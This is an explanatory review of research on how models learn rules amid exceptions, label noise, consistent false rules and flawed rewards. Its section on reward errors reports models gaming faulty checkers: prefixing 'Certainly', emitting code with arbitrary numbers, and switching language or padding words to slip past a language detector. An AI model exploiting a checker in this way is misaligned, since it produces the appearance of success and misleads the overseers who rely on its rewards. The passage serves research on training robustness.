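Each team has a rank r, and each pair in the training data can have its own stored correction t. A positive score means that team j wins. Pairs outside the training data have no correction, so the ranks alone decide them. Without regularisation, the model fits every training result with a score of exactly 1 for the winner, and among all the ways of doing so it picks the one with the lowest cost:

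cost = 2/(1 − α) × (sum of squared ranks) + 1/α × (sum of squared corrections)

The number α, between 0 and 1, describes how far the representation treats two teams as a single unit rather than separately. When α is close to 0, corrections are hard to learn and the model relies on ranks. At 0 it gives D, E and F the same rank and cannot learn the loop. When α is close to 1, ranks are hard to learn, and at 1 the model is a lookup table that cannot generalise to new pairs. For a network with one hidden layer of a standard type (ReLU), α is about 0.15.

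Minimising the cost for the nine teams gives these ranks:

| α | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.15 | 0.55 | 0.15 | −0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | −0.15 | −0.55 | −1.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.09 | −0.02 | −0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.02 | −0.09 | −0.36 |

In both rows, the order inside the loop is reversed, with F above D, because D has one win and two losses in training, while F has two wins and one loss. This also affects C and G, since C's only win is against D, which now looks weak, and G's only loss is to F, which now looks strong. C still ranks above G at α = 0.15, but their order switches at α = 1/3. At α = 0.5, the model therefore wrongly predicts that G beats C, although it still predicts that A beats I by a wide margin. Without the exception, kernel models never make such errors unless α is exactly 1.

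Regularisation makes matters worse. With a penalty on large weights, the score for a training pair that j won becomes

score = m + (1 − m)(rⱼ − rₖ)

where m falls from 1 towards 0 as the penalty grows. For D against E the rank difference is negative, so a strong enough penalty makes the model forget that D beats E, and likewise that E beats F. It still gets F against D right, because the distorted ranks agree with that result. The model thus keeps the exception and loses the ordinary results next to it. The penalty also pushes C below G. In the Rules-and-Facts model a moderate penalty often improved answers to new cases, but those cases came from the same distribution as the training data, whereas C against G is a kind of pair that the learner has never met.

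### The same errors in fine-tuned language models

Cheng and Lippl then tested these predictions on four language models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 families, with one to four billion weights each. They fine-tuned the models on questions about which of two sports teams, or which of two poker hands, would probably win. Some of the teams were invented, and they deliberately reversed some of the poker results. They adjusted all the weights, or only the last layer, or used LoRA, which needs less computation because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

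The models handled ordinary rankings well. With the exception added, they still usually did better than chance on pairs within the top or bottom group. They were much less reliable on pairs that spanned the loop or fell inside it, and some scored below 50%, which means they had learned the wrong answer rather than guessing.

The regularisation test is more convincing, because the theory predicts which pairs should fail. When the researchers strengthened the penalty while training the last layer of Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy on D against E and on E against F fell much faster than accuracy on F against D. The model's answers on C against G eventually became systematically wrong, while those on A against C never dropped below chance. Training only the last layer is the method closest to a kernel model, so the theory had the best chance of working here. All the tests used a single exception in the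 middle of a list. A network that reshapes its representation during training might avoid the problem.

### Splitting a rule that has already spread

In the league, the exception is present from the beginning. In other cases, an exception often appears only after the learner has settled on a broad rule. *Lifted Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, uses "lifting" to mean treating many cases as one group, and "shattering" to mean splitting that group when some members turn out to differ. It reports that language models often lift too early and have trouble shattering when the data contain nested rules.

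Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, ran experiments of this kind with numbers. The models first learned to label even numbers "positive", multiples of 3 "negative" and multiples of 5 "positive". Each training number belonged to only one of these groups, and none was a multiple of 4. The examples therefore fitted both a rule covering all even numbers and one that excluded multiples of 4. In a further stage, the models learned to label multiples of 4 "negative" while still seeing examples from the earlier groups with their old labels. Each stage had 32 examples.

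After the first stage, the seven Gemma, Qwen and Llama models mostly labelled multiples of 4 "positive", so they had adopted the broad rule. The later stage corrected this, but accuracy also fell on the other even numbers, even though their labels had not changed and the models were still being trained on them. It fell less on multiples of 5. Both groups are labelled "positive", so a general drift towards "negative" cannot explain the whole difference. The same thing happened without any training, when Park and Choi put the examples in the prompt along with up to eight counterexamples.

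Final accuracy, averaged over the four groups of numbers, was between 76% and 84% when the researchers adjusted all the weights, and between 65% and 90% with LoRA. A model that gave all even numbers the same label but made no other mistake would score 75%, because it would get three of the four groups right. Most of the models did little better than that, or worse, although eight examples of each group should have been enough to learn that the exceptions are multiples of 4.

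Park and Choi also trained the same models on all four groups from the start, instead of teaching them the broad rule first. With all weights adjustable, all seven models did worse that way, and with LoRA six of the seven did. For OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 under LoRA, however, training on everything at once was better at all ten checkpoints tested. The comparison is also hard to judge because the paper describes the amount of training in two incompatible ways. In one description both schedules have 300 steps in total, and in the other they have equal numbers of steps on the final rule.

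Park and Choi suggest that the even numbers share an internal state, so changing the answer for some changes it for others. Measurements of the models' activity loosely fit this explanation. As the Gemma and Qwen models learned the broad rule, their activity for multiples of 4 became closer to their activity for the other even numbers, relative to the other groups. In all five models measured, this closeness weakened after the exception was introduced. Nobody has yet switched off such a shared state to see whether the errors disappear.

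### How many exceptions a rule survives

The linguist Charles Yang proposed an exact answer in 2016. According to his Tolerance Principle, a learner who knows N items of some kind will adopt a rule for them only if the number of exceptions e is small enough:

e ≤ N / ln N

| Items known | Exceptions tolerated | Share of items |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.8 | 36% |
| 100 | 22 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 145 | 14% |
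| 10,000 | 1,086 | 11% |

The number of exceptions a rule can tolerate grows with vocabulary size, but the proportion shrinks. A child with a small vocabulary can therefore adopt a rule despite a proportion of exceptions that would be too high with a larger vocabulary.

The formula comes from an argument about speed. Suppose a speaker forming a verb's past tense first searches a list of exceptions, starting with the most common, and applies the rule only if the verb is not there. Every regular verb then takes e steps, one for each exception. A speaker without a rule must list all N verbs, but finds the common ones early. Because word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common word is a tenth as frequent as the most common one, the average search of this full list takes about N/ln N steps. The rule saves time when e is below roughly this number. For 100 verbs,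 calculating the averages without this approximation gives a break-even point of about 23 exceptions, close to the 22 in the table.

The principle is easy to test for two reasons. It counts each different item only once, so hearing "went" a thousand times adds one exception. It also predicts a sudden change at the threshold, where the learner goes from having a rule to having none.

Tests on infants have supported the Tolerance Principle. Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026), in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, describe an experiment by Shi and Emond in which 14-month-olds heard 16 sentences, most of which followed a word-order rule. The infants learned the rule when five sentences broke it but not when six did, which matches the principle's threshold of 5.77 exceptions for 16 items. They did about as well with five exceptions as with none, which is hard to reconcile with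 a gradual decline in learning as exceptions increase.

Friedman and colleagues looked for the same threshold in BabyBERTa, a small language model designed to learn from about as much language as a child encounters. They trained many copies from scratch on sentences of invented words. Each sentence presented three words, A, B and C, and then repeated them in a different order, which was BAC in regular sentences and ACB in exceptions. They then tested the model on new words to see whether it assigned a higher probability to BAC than to CAB, an order it had never seen.

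Accuracy declined gradually as exceptions became more common, and it often stayed high well beyond the predicted threshold. None of six statistical tests showed a significant drop at that threshold. The pattern was the same for a simpler rule, that strings of sixteen binary digits should begin with 1.

The word-order test is lenient, though. A model could prefer BAC to CAB simply because it had seen BAC and not CAB, without treating BAC as the rule and ACB as the exception. The binary test avoids this problem by comparing the majority pattern with the minority one, but a model can prefer the majority pattern without having learned a rule. BabyBERTa also needed thousands of sentences to learn the word order that infants learn from 16. Friedman and colleagues conclude that the model learns by a different mechanism from infants. That conclusion is compatible with the principle as a claim about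 children, but weakens it as a claim about learning in general, which is how Yang presents it.

Results from networks that learn arithmetic support the same conclusion. Doshi and colleagues' network learned modular addition even though about 1,650 of its 4,700 training answers were wrong, nearly three times the 556 that the principle allows.

Critics of the principle have a more basic complaint, which *Historical and psycholinguistic perspectives on morphological productivity* (2025) puts as a question: "But what counts as an exception?" "Sang" is an exception to "-ed" but follows a small pattern of its own with "rang" and "sprang". Yang answers by applying the formula again within smaller groups. Of the eight verbs sing, ring, spring, bring, sting, fling, swing and cling, three change their vowel to "a" and five do not. The formula allows only 3.8 exceptions among eight items, so the pattern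 should not become a rule. But the result depends on which verbs are in the group. With only the first four, there is one exception and the limit is 2.9, so the pattern passes. Without an independent way to decide how learners form their groups, the exact threshold is less of a constraint than it appears.

Another dispute is about repetition. In a 2025 experiment by Jarosz and colleagues, adults learning an artificial language were influenced both by how many different words followed a pattern and by how often they heard each word. A defender of the principle can answer this result by limiting the principle to children. In an experiment by Schuler, Yang and Newport, children aged five to seven behaved as the principle predicts, while adults matched the frequencies they had heard.

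### Frequency, clustering and position

Frequency can mean either the share of exceptions or the number of times each example is repeated. BabyBERTa did about equally well with 4,000 sentences shown ten times and with 10,000 shown four times, so repetition can partly replace variety in a network, contrary to the Tolerance Principle. Sabatelli's experiment does not separate the share of exceptions from their number. The total stayed at 256 points, so making exceptions rarer also reduced their number from about 100 to six, and either change could explain the larger fallback. Equal frequency does not by itself prevent interference. Park and Choi's models saw as many examples of the unchanged even numbers as of the multiples of 4, but still got worse at the unchanged even numbers.

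Exceptions that resemble one another seem to be easier to learn but more harmful to the rule. They reinforce one another, like the "pockets" that Daelemans and colleagues found in language, but they also shift the model's predictions for similar regular cases in the same direction. When Park and Choi let the multiples of 5 include numbers that were also divisible by 2, 3 or 4, accuracy on these multiples generally fell further after the exception was introduced. Doshi and colleagues' wrong sums were random, so they had no common direction, which may be why so many of them did so little harm. Nobody has compared equal numbers of clustered and scattered exceptions to the same rule.

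An exception's position matters most in the league table, where a single exception among nine results causes errors even though the Tolerance Principle would allow four. The damage depends on the teams around it. Adding one team to each end of the league lowers the value of α at which C's counterpart falls below G's from 0.33 to 0.17, barely above the value for an ordinary ReLU network. Putting the two extra teams inside the loop lowers it only to 0.31. In Cheng and Lippl's language models, too, a longer league hurt accuracy more than a longer loop. *A Mathematical Theory of Relational Generalization in the Face of Exceptions* (Cheng and Lippl, 2025), an earlier study of seven items, put the limit at about 0.3 for an exception between the third and fifth. The 2026 analysis of league length kept the loop in the middle, so it did not test how much an upset near the top or bottom would disturb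 the rest of the order.

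## Random errors and consistent errors in training data

Doshi and colleagues trained a network on data that included random wrong sums, and it still learned to add. Many errors in real data are not random. A typing error might turn 15 into 11, but a student who believes that 3(x + 5) equals 3x + 5 will make the same mistake in every exercise, so the answers follow a false rule. If training favours right answers because they are right, a network should learn the correct rule despite either kind of error, but if training favours whatever the network can predict, it should do so only when the errors are random.

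### Label noise and the most common answer

Early experiments suggested that image classifiers could tolerate many random labelling errors. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of correctly labelled pictures and added increasing numbers of copies with random labels. On MNIST, with 100 random labels for every correct one, a convolutional network classified 91% of new digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, with ten random labels for every correct one, a larger network reached 85% accuracy.

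Counting the labels makes this less surprising. Some random labels are right by chance, so out of 101 labels for a picture of a digit, about 11 name the correct digit and about 10 name each of the nine others. Most of the labels are wrong, but the correct one is still the most common. A network that merely reproduced these frequencies and answered with the most probable class would always be right.

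Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors that favoured particular classes. With 20 noisy labels for every correct one, they made one wrong class increasingly common for each digit. Accuracy stayed close to what it was with evenly spread errors until the wrong class was almost as common as the correct one.

A network needs enough data to detect a correct label's small lead over the wrong ones. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels with ten random labels for each, and about 10,000 with fifty. With few examples, the random labels do not cancel out well in the averaged gradient.

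Later theory partly supports this. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) gives guarantees for errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, but leaves errors that depend on the class for future work. *Label Noise* (2024) covers errors that depend on the individual input, and finds that training as if all the labels were correct is close to the best possible strategy in the worst case. Even the best possible strategy can do badly, because if most pictures of wolves are labelled "husky", a learner can't detect the mistake from the labels alone.

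### Comparing one wrong answer at a time

Language models assign a probability to every possible text, which allows a finer test than counting right answers. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the data, the errors were random. For example, the last step of a solution might turn 6x + 15 − 4x into 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the other, a single false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c, produced the errors for all problems of the same type.

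In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov showed a model the right solution and one wrong solution and checked which got the higher probability, but later found that this test is biased. Suppose that half of the answers to some type of problem are right, and that the errors take N = 4 different forms, all equally common. A model that only copies these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.125. The right answer is then more probable than any one wrong answer, with 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125) = 80% of their combined probability. The model appears to prefer the truth only because the other half of the probability is divided among four wrong answers.

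A single false rule produces only one wrong answer, which gets all of the other half, so the same test gives 50%. A model with no preference would therefore seem to resist random errors and accept consistent ones.

Krestnikov's solution is the aggregate share, which compares the right answer with every wrong answer that the error-generating program could have produced for that problem:

share = P(right) / (P(right) + P(wrong₁) + … + P(wrong_N))

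In the example, this is 0.5/(0.5 + 4 × 0.125) = 50%, which correctly shows no preference. When right and wrong solutions are equally common, a model that copies frequencies scores 50% however many forms the errors take.

The problem remains when the model writes its own answer, because random errors are divided among different wrong answers, which leaves the right answer as the most probable single one. The largest models in the main experiments, with 86 million weights, solved 52.8% of problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the false rules. That advantage is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that training made correct answers more probable than their frequency in the data would. The same is true of the accuracy figures in Rolnick and colleagues' experiments.

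### Random errors against one false rule

When the errors were random, the model with 86 million weights gave the right answer 59.0% of the probability, nine points above an even split. The biased tests compared the right answer only with the one wrong answer used in training. In them, the right answer had 77.6% of the probability and was the more probable answer in 87.4% of comparisons, so they overstated the excess above 50% three- to fourfold. When the errors followed consistent false rules, the right answer had 48.8%, which is essentially no preference.

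Results from smaller models are harder to interpret. With random errors, the share was 18.6% at 3.5 million weights and 44.1% at 26 million. These low shares do not necessarily show a preference for wrong answers, since a model that cannot do the mathematics also spreads its probability over them. In a related check, a model with 3.5 million weights scored only 64.1% after training on right answers alone, which should have produced a score close to 100%. In a second set of data, each problem appeared only once, with either a right or a wrong solution. The preference for right solutions was already visible there at 12 million weights (57.6%) and was 59.4% at 86 million.

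Krestnikov then repeated the comparison with larger models of a different design, using problems that were not in the training data. The table gives the right answer's share of the probability, in per cent, for problems where the right and wrong solutions were equally long. A model that copied frequencies would score between 50 and 51.3.

| What determines the wrong answer | 418M weights | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
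|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chance | 56.8 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 56.6 |
| one false rule | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
| one digit in the problem | 44.7 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 43.7 |
| all the numbers in the problem | 56.1 | 54.8 | not run | 53.2 | 54.6 |

The difference between random errors and a consistent false rule appears at every model size, but it does not grow with size, even though the largest model has about seven times as many weights as the smallest. These models were trained for less than half a pass through their data, so longer training might change this result. Network design may also matter. A model nearly the same size as the smallest one in the table, but with the older GPT-2 design, scored 51.2% with random errors, which is too close to 50% to show a preference.

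### Wrong answers that a model can predict

The errors in the last two rows of the table are equally consistent but not equally predictable. In the "one digit" condition, the program used the last digit of one number in the problem to pick from a fixed list of ten corrections, then added that correction to the true answer. For instance, the rule might make the answer 4 too high whenever that number ended in 3. In the "all the numbers" condition, the choice of correction depended on the sum of every number in the problem. Both procedures are fixed, but the models partly learned the simple one and never learned the complicated one.

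When the models could not learn how the wrong answer was chosen, the results looked like those for random errors. When they could, the right answer's share fell below 50%. When the correction depended on the sum of two or three digits, a rule the models learned less well, the share was 48% to 49%. A fixed rule behind the errors therefore helps them compete with the truth only if the model can learn that rule.

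At 474 million weights, the right answer had 65.1% of the probability when compared only with the wrong answer that the digit selected, so the results do not show that these models preferred the false answers. Its overall share fell below 50% because the models also gave probability to wrong answers that the digit did not select. The models may have been less sure of the right answer, but Krestnikov saved only ratios of probabilities and deleted the weights, so the results cannot show whether this happened. The random and "one digit" conditions also used different sets of problems.

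When the errors are consistent, their frequency strongly affects which answer the model prefers. When 20% of the problems had right solutions and the other 80% had solutions that followed the false rules, a model with 3.5 million weights gave the false answer the higher probability in 90% of pairs. With 40% right and 60% false, it did so in 72%. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one wrong answer to compare. A model that copied the frequencies perfectly would choose the false answer every time, so these figures show the model following the majority of its training data.

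Even when random errors outnumber correct answers, a model can give the correct answers more probability than their share of the training data. When each problem appeared once with the right answer and four times with different random errors, the model with 86 million weights assigned the right answer a probability of 36.1%, compared with 20% if it had copied the frequencies in the data. Correct answers were equally rare in both experiments, though the model sizes and measures differed.

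One consistent false rule did less well than the correct one. It changed answers through a single stored constant and left the rest of each worked solution correct. The right answer had 55.6% of the probability against this rule in the model with 86 million weights, and more in the smaller models. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception. Consistency alone therefore does not guarantee that a false rule will do as well as the correct one, and nobody yet knows which other properties matter.

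Evidence from ordinary text is limited. Krestnikov also trained models on a mix of unaltered Wikipedia paragraphs and paragraphs in which one fixed scheme replaced names, dates and numbers. The models chose the original in only 46% to 49% of pairs, so they did not filter out consistent substitutions there either. Krestnikov could not properly test random substitutions, because a typical paragraph had eight places to alter and thousands of possible replacements for each. The rest of the evidence comes from synthetic mathematics, in models far smaller than commercial ones, and from a single-author preprint.

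### The compression explanation

The title refers to an explanation that the paper's experiments no longer support very well. According to the minimum description length principle, the best theory of some data is the one that minimises the combined length of the theory and a description of whatever it leaves unexplained. A few rules of algebra account for all the right answers, whereas random errors have to be listed one by one, so a learner that compresses its data should favour the right answers. But a consistent false rule is about as short as a true one, so compression should not favour the true one.

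Those two predictions roughly match the results at 86 million weights and above. The principle also makes a more demanding prediction, that models should favour the truth more as the false system becomes more complicated. For example, if one of ten false rules is picked at random for each problem, a description of the data has to include which rule was used, which takes about 3.3 bits per problem.

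In the first version of the paper, the right answer won more of the pairwise comparisons as the number of false rules increased from one to ten, up to about 90%, which seemed to confirm this. But its aggregate share of the probability fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. That experiment used the smallest model, for which the aggregate share is least reliable, but a similar experiment with a model of 86 million weights also showed no gain. In that experiment, a false rule needed a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. As the table grew, the right answer's score against a single wrong answer rose steadily from 55.6% to 71.8%, while its aggregate share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%. More complicated false systems had more possible wrong answers, so each one received less probability and was easier to beat.

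Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that the preference for truth increases with the complexity of the false system. The paper also no longer claims that the effect is present at every model size, or that models prefer consistent falsehoods to the truth. The false solutions were slightly shorter, which made them more probable. In the main experiment, the right answer's share against the false rules ranged from 43.5% to 48.8% across model sizes. Length may not fully explain why these shares were below 50%, because comparing only solutions of equal length raised them only to between 46.7% and 49.3%.

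The experiments measured how models divide probability between right and wrong answers, and found that the division changes when the wrong answers become predictable. They did not measure compression inside the models. The "one digit" result is compatible with the compression account, because if a digit reveals the wrong answer to each problem, a description of the data no longer has to record that answer separately. But learnable errors are easier to predict and also take less space to store, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Krestnikov now describes compression as the motivation for the work.

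Language models might also learn to distinguish truth from falsehood if true statements in their training data tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) studied data with this pattern, where recognising that a text has been accurate so far helps a model predict what comes next. A one-layer toy model trained on such data developed an internal distinction between true and false statements. This mechanism depends on how statements are grouped in the data, and a model that represents the distinction doesn't necessarily give true answers more probability.

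### Labels written by other models

Developers increasingly train models on answers written by other models, whose errors are rarely random. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studied this problem by training a stronger model on artificial labels. Some had random errors, and others had errors that the stronger model could imitate perfectly. The paper concluded that what the stronger model learns depends heavily on the structure of the errors, as well as on their number.

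*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) compares random errors with models' own errors more directly. Transformers learned arithmetic on numbers of up to ten digits, then trained on their own answers to longer problems. When the researchers randomly corrupted labels at a later stage, the models still performed well with up to 80% of the labels corrupted. Self-generated data did more harm than randomly corrupted data of similar accuracy, with the same number of examples and training steps.

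A model can inherit specific errors from its training labels. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) trained a smaller model to find names in text, using labels from a large language model, and compared the two models' mistakes on test data. About 79% of the names that the smaller model missed were in places where the large model had also made an error. For names marked with the wrong type, such as a person labelled as a place, the figure was 55%. Some of the overlap may come from passages that are difficult for any model, so these percentages may overstate the share of errors that training passed on.

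### Errors in rewards

The difference between random and consistent errors becomes larger when a model can influence which errors it meets. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem, a checking program accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the accepted answers more likely. The checker can make mistakes too. If it accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction r of right ones, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers is

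J = (1 − r) − a

Reversing 40% of the checker's verdicts at random leaves J = 0.2, so right answers still earn more than wrong ones on average. Reversing half of them leaves J = 0 and nothing to learn from, much like a tie between two labels. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. In one of them, a model with seven billion weights scored 72.02% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. But another model collapsed with only 30% reversed, which J does not predict.

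*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic mistakes by a checker that graded models' sums of decimal numbers. Moderate random mistakes slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. Systematically rejecting right answers in a particular format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format. Even rejecting every answer written in English only delayed learning. One model switched to Chinese, and the other added repetitive words that stopped the language detector from recognising its answers as English.

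Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model began its solutions with that word and still reasoned mostly correctly, but it stopped improving early. When the checker accepted any answer containing "python", the model wrote program code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct checker.

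The initial number of errors did not predict the model's final accuracy. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. They then halved this range so that the checker accepted near misses on only one side. This checker initially made fewer errors, but the model's final accuracy was worse, probably because all the errors pushed the model in the same direction.

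These researchers inserted the errors deliberately. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) argues that the errors of real checkers are persistent and tied to particular tasks, unlike the random corruption in most earlier studies. Such errors may be consistent and still not spread to other problems. In one case Gupta and Joshi describe, gaps in a set of software tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out problems. A missing test for one program gives the model no general trick to learn, such as adding the word "Certainly" to any answer.

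## How much variety a rule needs before it is learned

A system can fail to learn a rule even from error-free data if the examples are too much alike. In modular addition, a larger dataset took more resources to memorise, while the resources needed for the rule stayed the same. This happened only because every added example was a new question. Copies of old questions would have increased neither requirement, so the variety of examples matters here rather than their number.

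*Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of variety while holding the amount of data fixed. It trained a program to judge whether a text was in a language model's training data, always using 18,000 examples but drawing them from between one and 30 combinations of model and dataset. With one combination, the program scored 0.998 on its own training examples and 0.796 on new material, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 30 combinations, the gap between the two scores shrank from 0.202 to 0.002. Examples from a single combination had apparently let the program rely on the quirks of one model.

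Repeating the same training contexts also adds no new distinctions for a model to learn. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proved that the simplest model with the lowest possible prediction loss separates only the situations that its training contexts distinguish. The proof describes the best possible solution, though, and gradient descent may find another.

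### Regression from examples in the prompt

The most precise measurements of the variety needed come from studies of in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023), each task is a list of eight hidden numbers, w. The transformer sees up to 16 inputs x, also lists of eight numbers, each followed by a target y = w · x plus random noise. It has to predict each target from the current input and the earlier pairs.

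Each training sequence uses a task from a fixed pool of D tasks, where D is the task diversity. The inputs and noise are new each time, so no sequence repeats. Memorising here means storing the tasks rather than the sequences.

There are two sensible ways to predict the next target. Both estimate the hidden numbers and then multiply the estimate, ŵ, by the new input. The memorising predictor takes a weighted average of the tasks in the pool:

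ŵ = p₁w₁ + … + p_D w_D, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Here Eᵢ is the sum of the squared errors that task i would have made on the pairs so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The weights pᵢ add up to 1, and tasks that fit the pairs well get most of the weight. The general predictor is ridge regression, a standard statistical formula that makes no use of the pool:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

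The rows of X are the inputs so far, y lists their targets, and I is the identity matrix. When a task is a single number, the slope, the formula reduces to Σxy / (Σx² + σ²).

Suppose that the pool contains only the slopes 1 and 3, that σ² is 0.25, and that every input happens to be 1. Leaving the noise out of the targets, the predictors give these estimates:

| True slope | Pairs seen | Memorising predictor | Ridge regression |
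|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in the pool) | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 (in the pool) | 4 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 1.8 (new) | 1 | 1.34 | 1.44 |
| 1.8 (new) | 4 | 1.00 | 1.69 |

On the familiar task, the memorising predictor gives the correct answer after one pair, when ridge regression is still less accurate. On the new task, more evidence makes the memorising predictor assign a higher probability to a wrong answer. Training uses only tasks from the pool, so for any finite pool the memorising predictor has a lower training loss than ridge regression. A transformer that learned ridge regression would therefore fit its training data less well than it could.

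Raventós and colleagues nevertheless found that transformers do this when the pool is large enough. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million sequences for each pool size. With up to about 64 tasks, the models behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks they increasingly resembled ridge regression.

To find where the change happens, the researchers trained the models on more sequences without adding tasks. The extra training moved the models away from ridge regression when the pool had 16,384 tasks or fewer, and towards it when the pool had 32,768 or more. The threshold for a smaller, four-layer transformer was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training that model four times as long did not change the result.

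These pools are tiny compared with the space of possible tasks. The threshold roughly doubled each time the hidden numbers per task doubled, from 8 to 16 and then to 32, although the number of tasks needed to fill the space grows exponentially. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) also relates the change from memorising to learning the rule to the number of tasks divided by the number of dimensions, for a simplified transformer.

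Imprecise memory of the pool, at least of the kind Raventós and colleagues tested, does not account for the transformer's result. They blurred the tasks in the memorising predictor, choosing the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still did better.

### Whether the general solution lasts

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offered an explanation based on a trade-off between loss and complexity. They treated training as a gradual weighing of evidence between the two predictors:

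log odds of memorising = γ · N^(1−α) · L − C

N is the number of training steps. L is the difference in loss between the two predictors on the training tasks, which favours memorising. C is the difference in their complexity, which favours the general solution. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing a program for each predictor together with any data it needs. The memorising program needs a table of all the training tasks, so it grows with the number of tasks, while the program for the general solution stays the same size.

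A larger pool also reduces L, because it contains tasks close to any new one and the two predictors therefore give nearly the same answers. Both effects favour the general solution, but only the loss term grows with training, so the formula predicts that the model will eventually switch to memorising whenever memorising has the lower loss. The time until the switch grows faster than linearly with the size of the pool, so with enough tasks the general solution could persist throughout any practical training run.

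The formula has three adjustable numbers: α, γ and one that sets how strongly complexity counts. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted these to 80% of the combinations of pool size and training time in each of their settings, which covered regression and two other kinds of task. The predictions matched the transformers closely, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression, where 1 is a perfect match. However, the estimate of complexity is cruder than this fit suggests. In three of the classification settings, it failed to capture the models' tendency to memorise when the pool was small, and the researchers compensated by counting the general program as five times its actual size.

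Wurgaft and colleagues also disputed the claim that models above the threshold only move towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues had measured the distance to ridge regression by itself. Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distances to both ridge regression and the memorising predictor over 100,000 steps. Models with pools of 256 or 512 tasks came closer to ridge regression but approached the memorising predictor even faster. A model can approach both because it starts out far from both.

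This shows which way the models were moving, but they had not yet switched, so the eventual switch is an extrapolation. The pools were also much smaller than those in the 2023 experiment, and the targets were less noisy, which makes it easier to recognise a task. In an easier setting, predicting the colours of balls drawn from urns, the researchers trained for up to ten million steps to observe late switches. The last two did not fit the formula because the approach to memorising had slowed.

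*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) repeated the regression experiment and again found a clear threshold of task variety above which transformers never stopped using ridge regression. It considers limited capacity, too little training and a loss of flexibility late in training as possible causes, without settling on one.

Capacity affects the threshold. Adding layers or widening the four-layer model raised it, although widening the eight-layer model made no difference. Wurgaft and colleagues' wider networks also memorised more. *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data* (2026) reports that a larger model also needed more data before it generalised instead of memorising. In modular addition, where the rule fits the training data perfectly, larger networks instead needed fewer examples to grok. The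 results probably differ because, in regression, extra capacity lets the model reach a lower loss by memorising than it could by learning the rule.

### A race between two circuits

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined how the two solutions form inside a network. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences generated by a pool of Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities.

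The memorising solution identifies the chain and looks up its stored table. The general solution looks back through the sequence for earlier occurrences of the current state and counts what came next, which works for any chain. The researchers traced a separate circuit for each solution. At first, all the networks predicted each state only from its overall frequency in the sequence. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains then began to memorise, while those trained on more abruptly learned the general solution.

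Once there were enough chains, adding more did not change how long a network took to learn counting. More chains therefore helped the rule by hindering the competing circuit. The network's output is roughly a mixture of the two circuits' predictions, and training gives more weight to whichever currently predicts better. That circuit also receives larger gradients, while the other learns more slowly. A small early lead can therefore determine which circuit dominates, even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

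Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the speed of each circuit. Slowing the counting circuit roughly doubled the number of chains at which generalisation began. Helping the memorising circuit by giving it the identity of the chain that produced the sequence raised that number about tenfold.

The slowing experiment weakened the gradients for one component of the counting circuit without changing what the network could compute, so each solution's loss and complexity stayed the same. A trade-off between loss and complexity therefore cannot by itself explain why the threshold moved. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula might match the new threshold with different fitted numbers, but it does not describe how fast each circuit forms.

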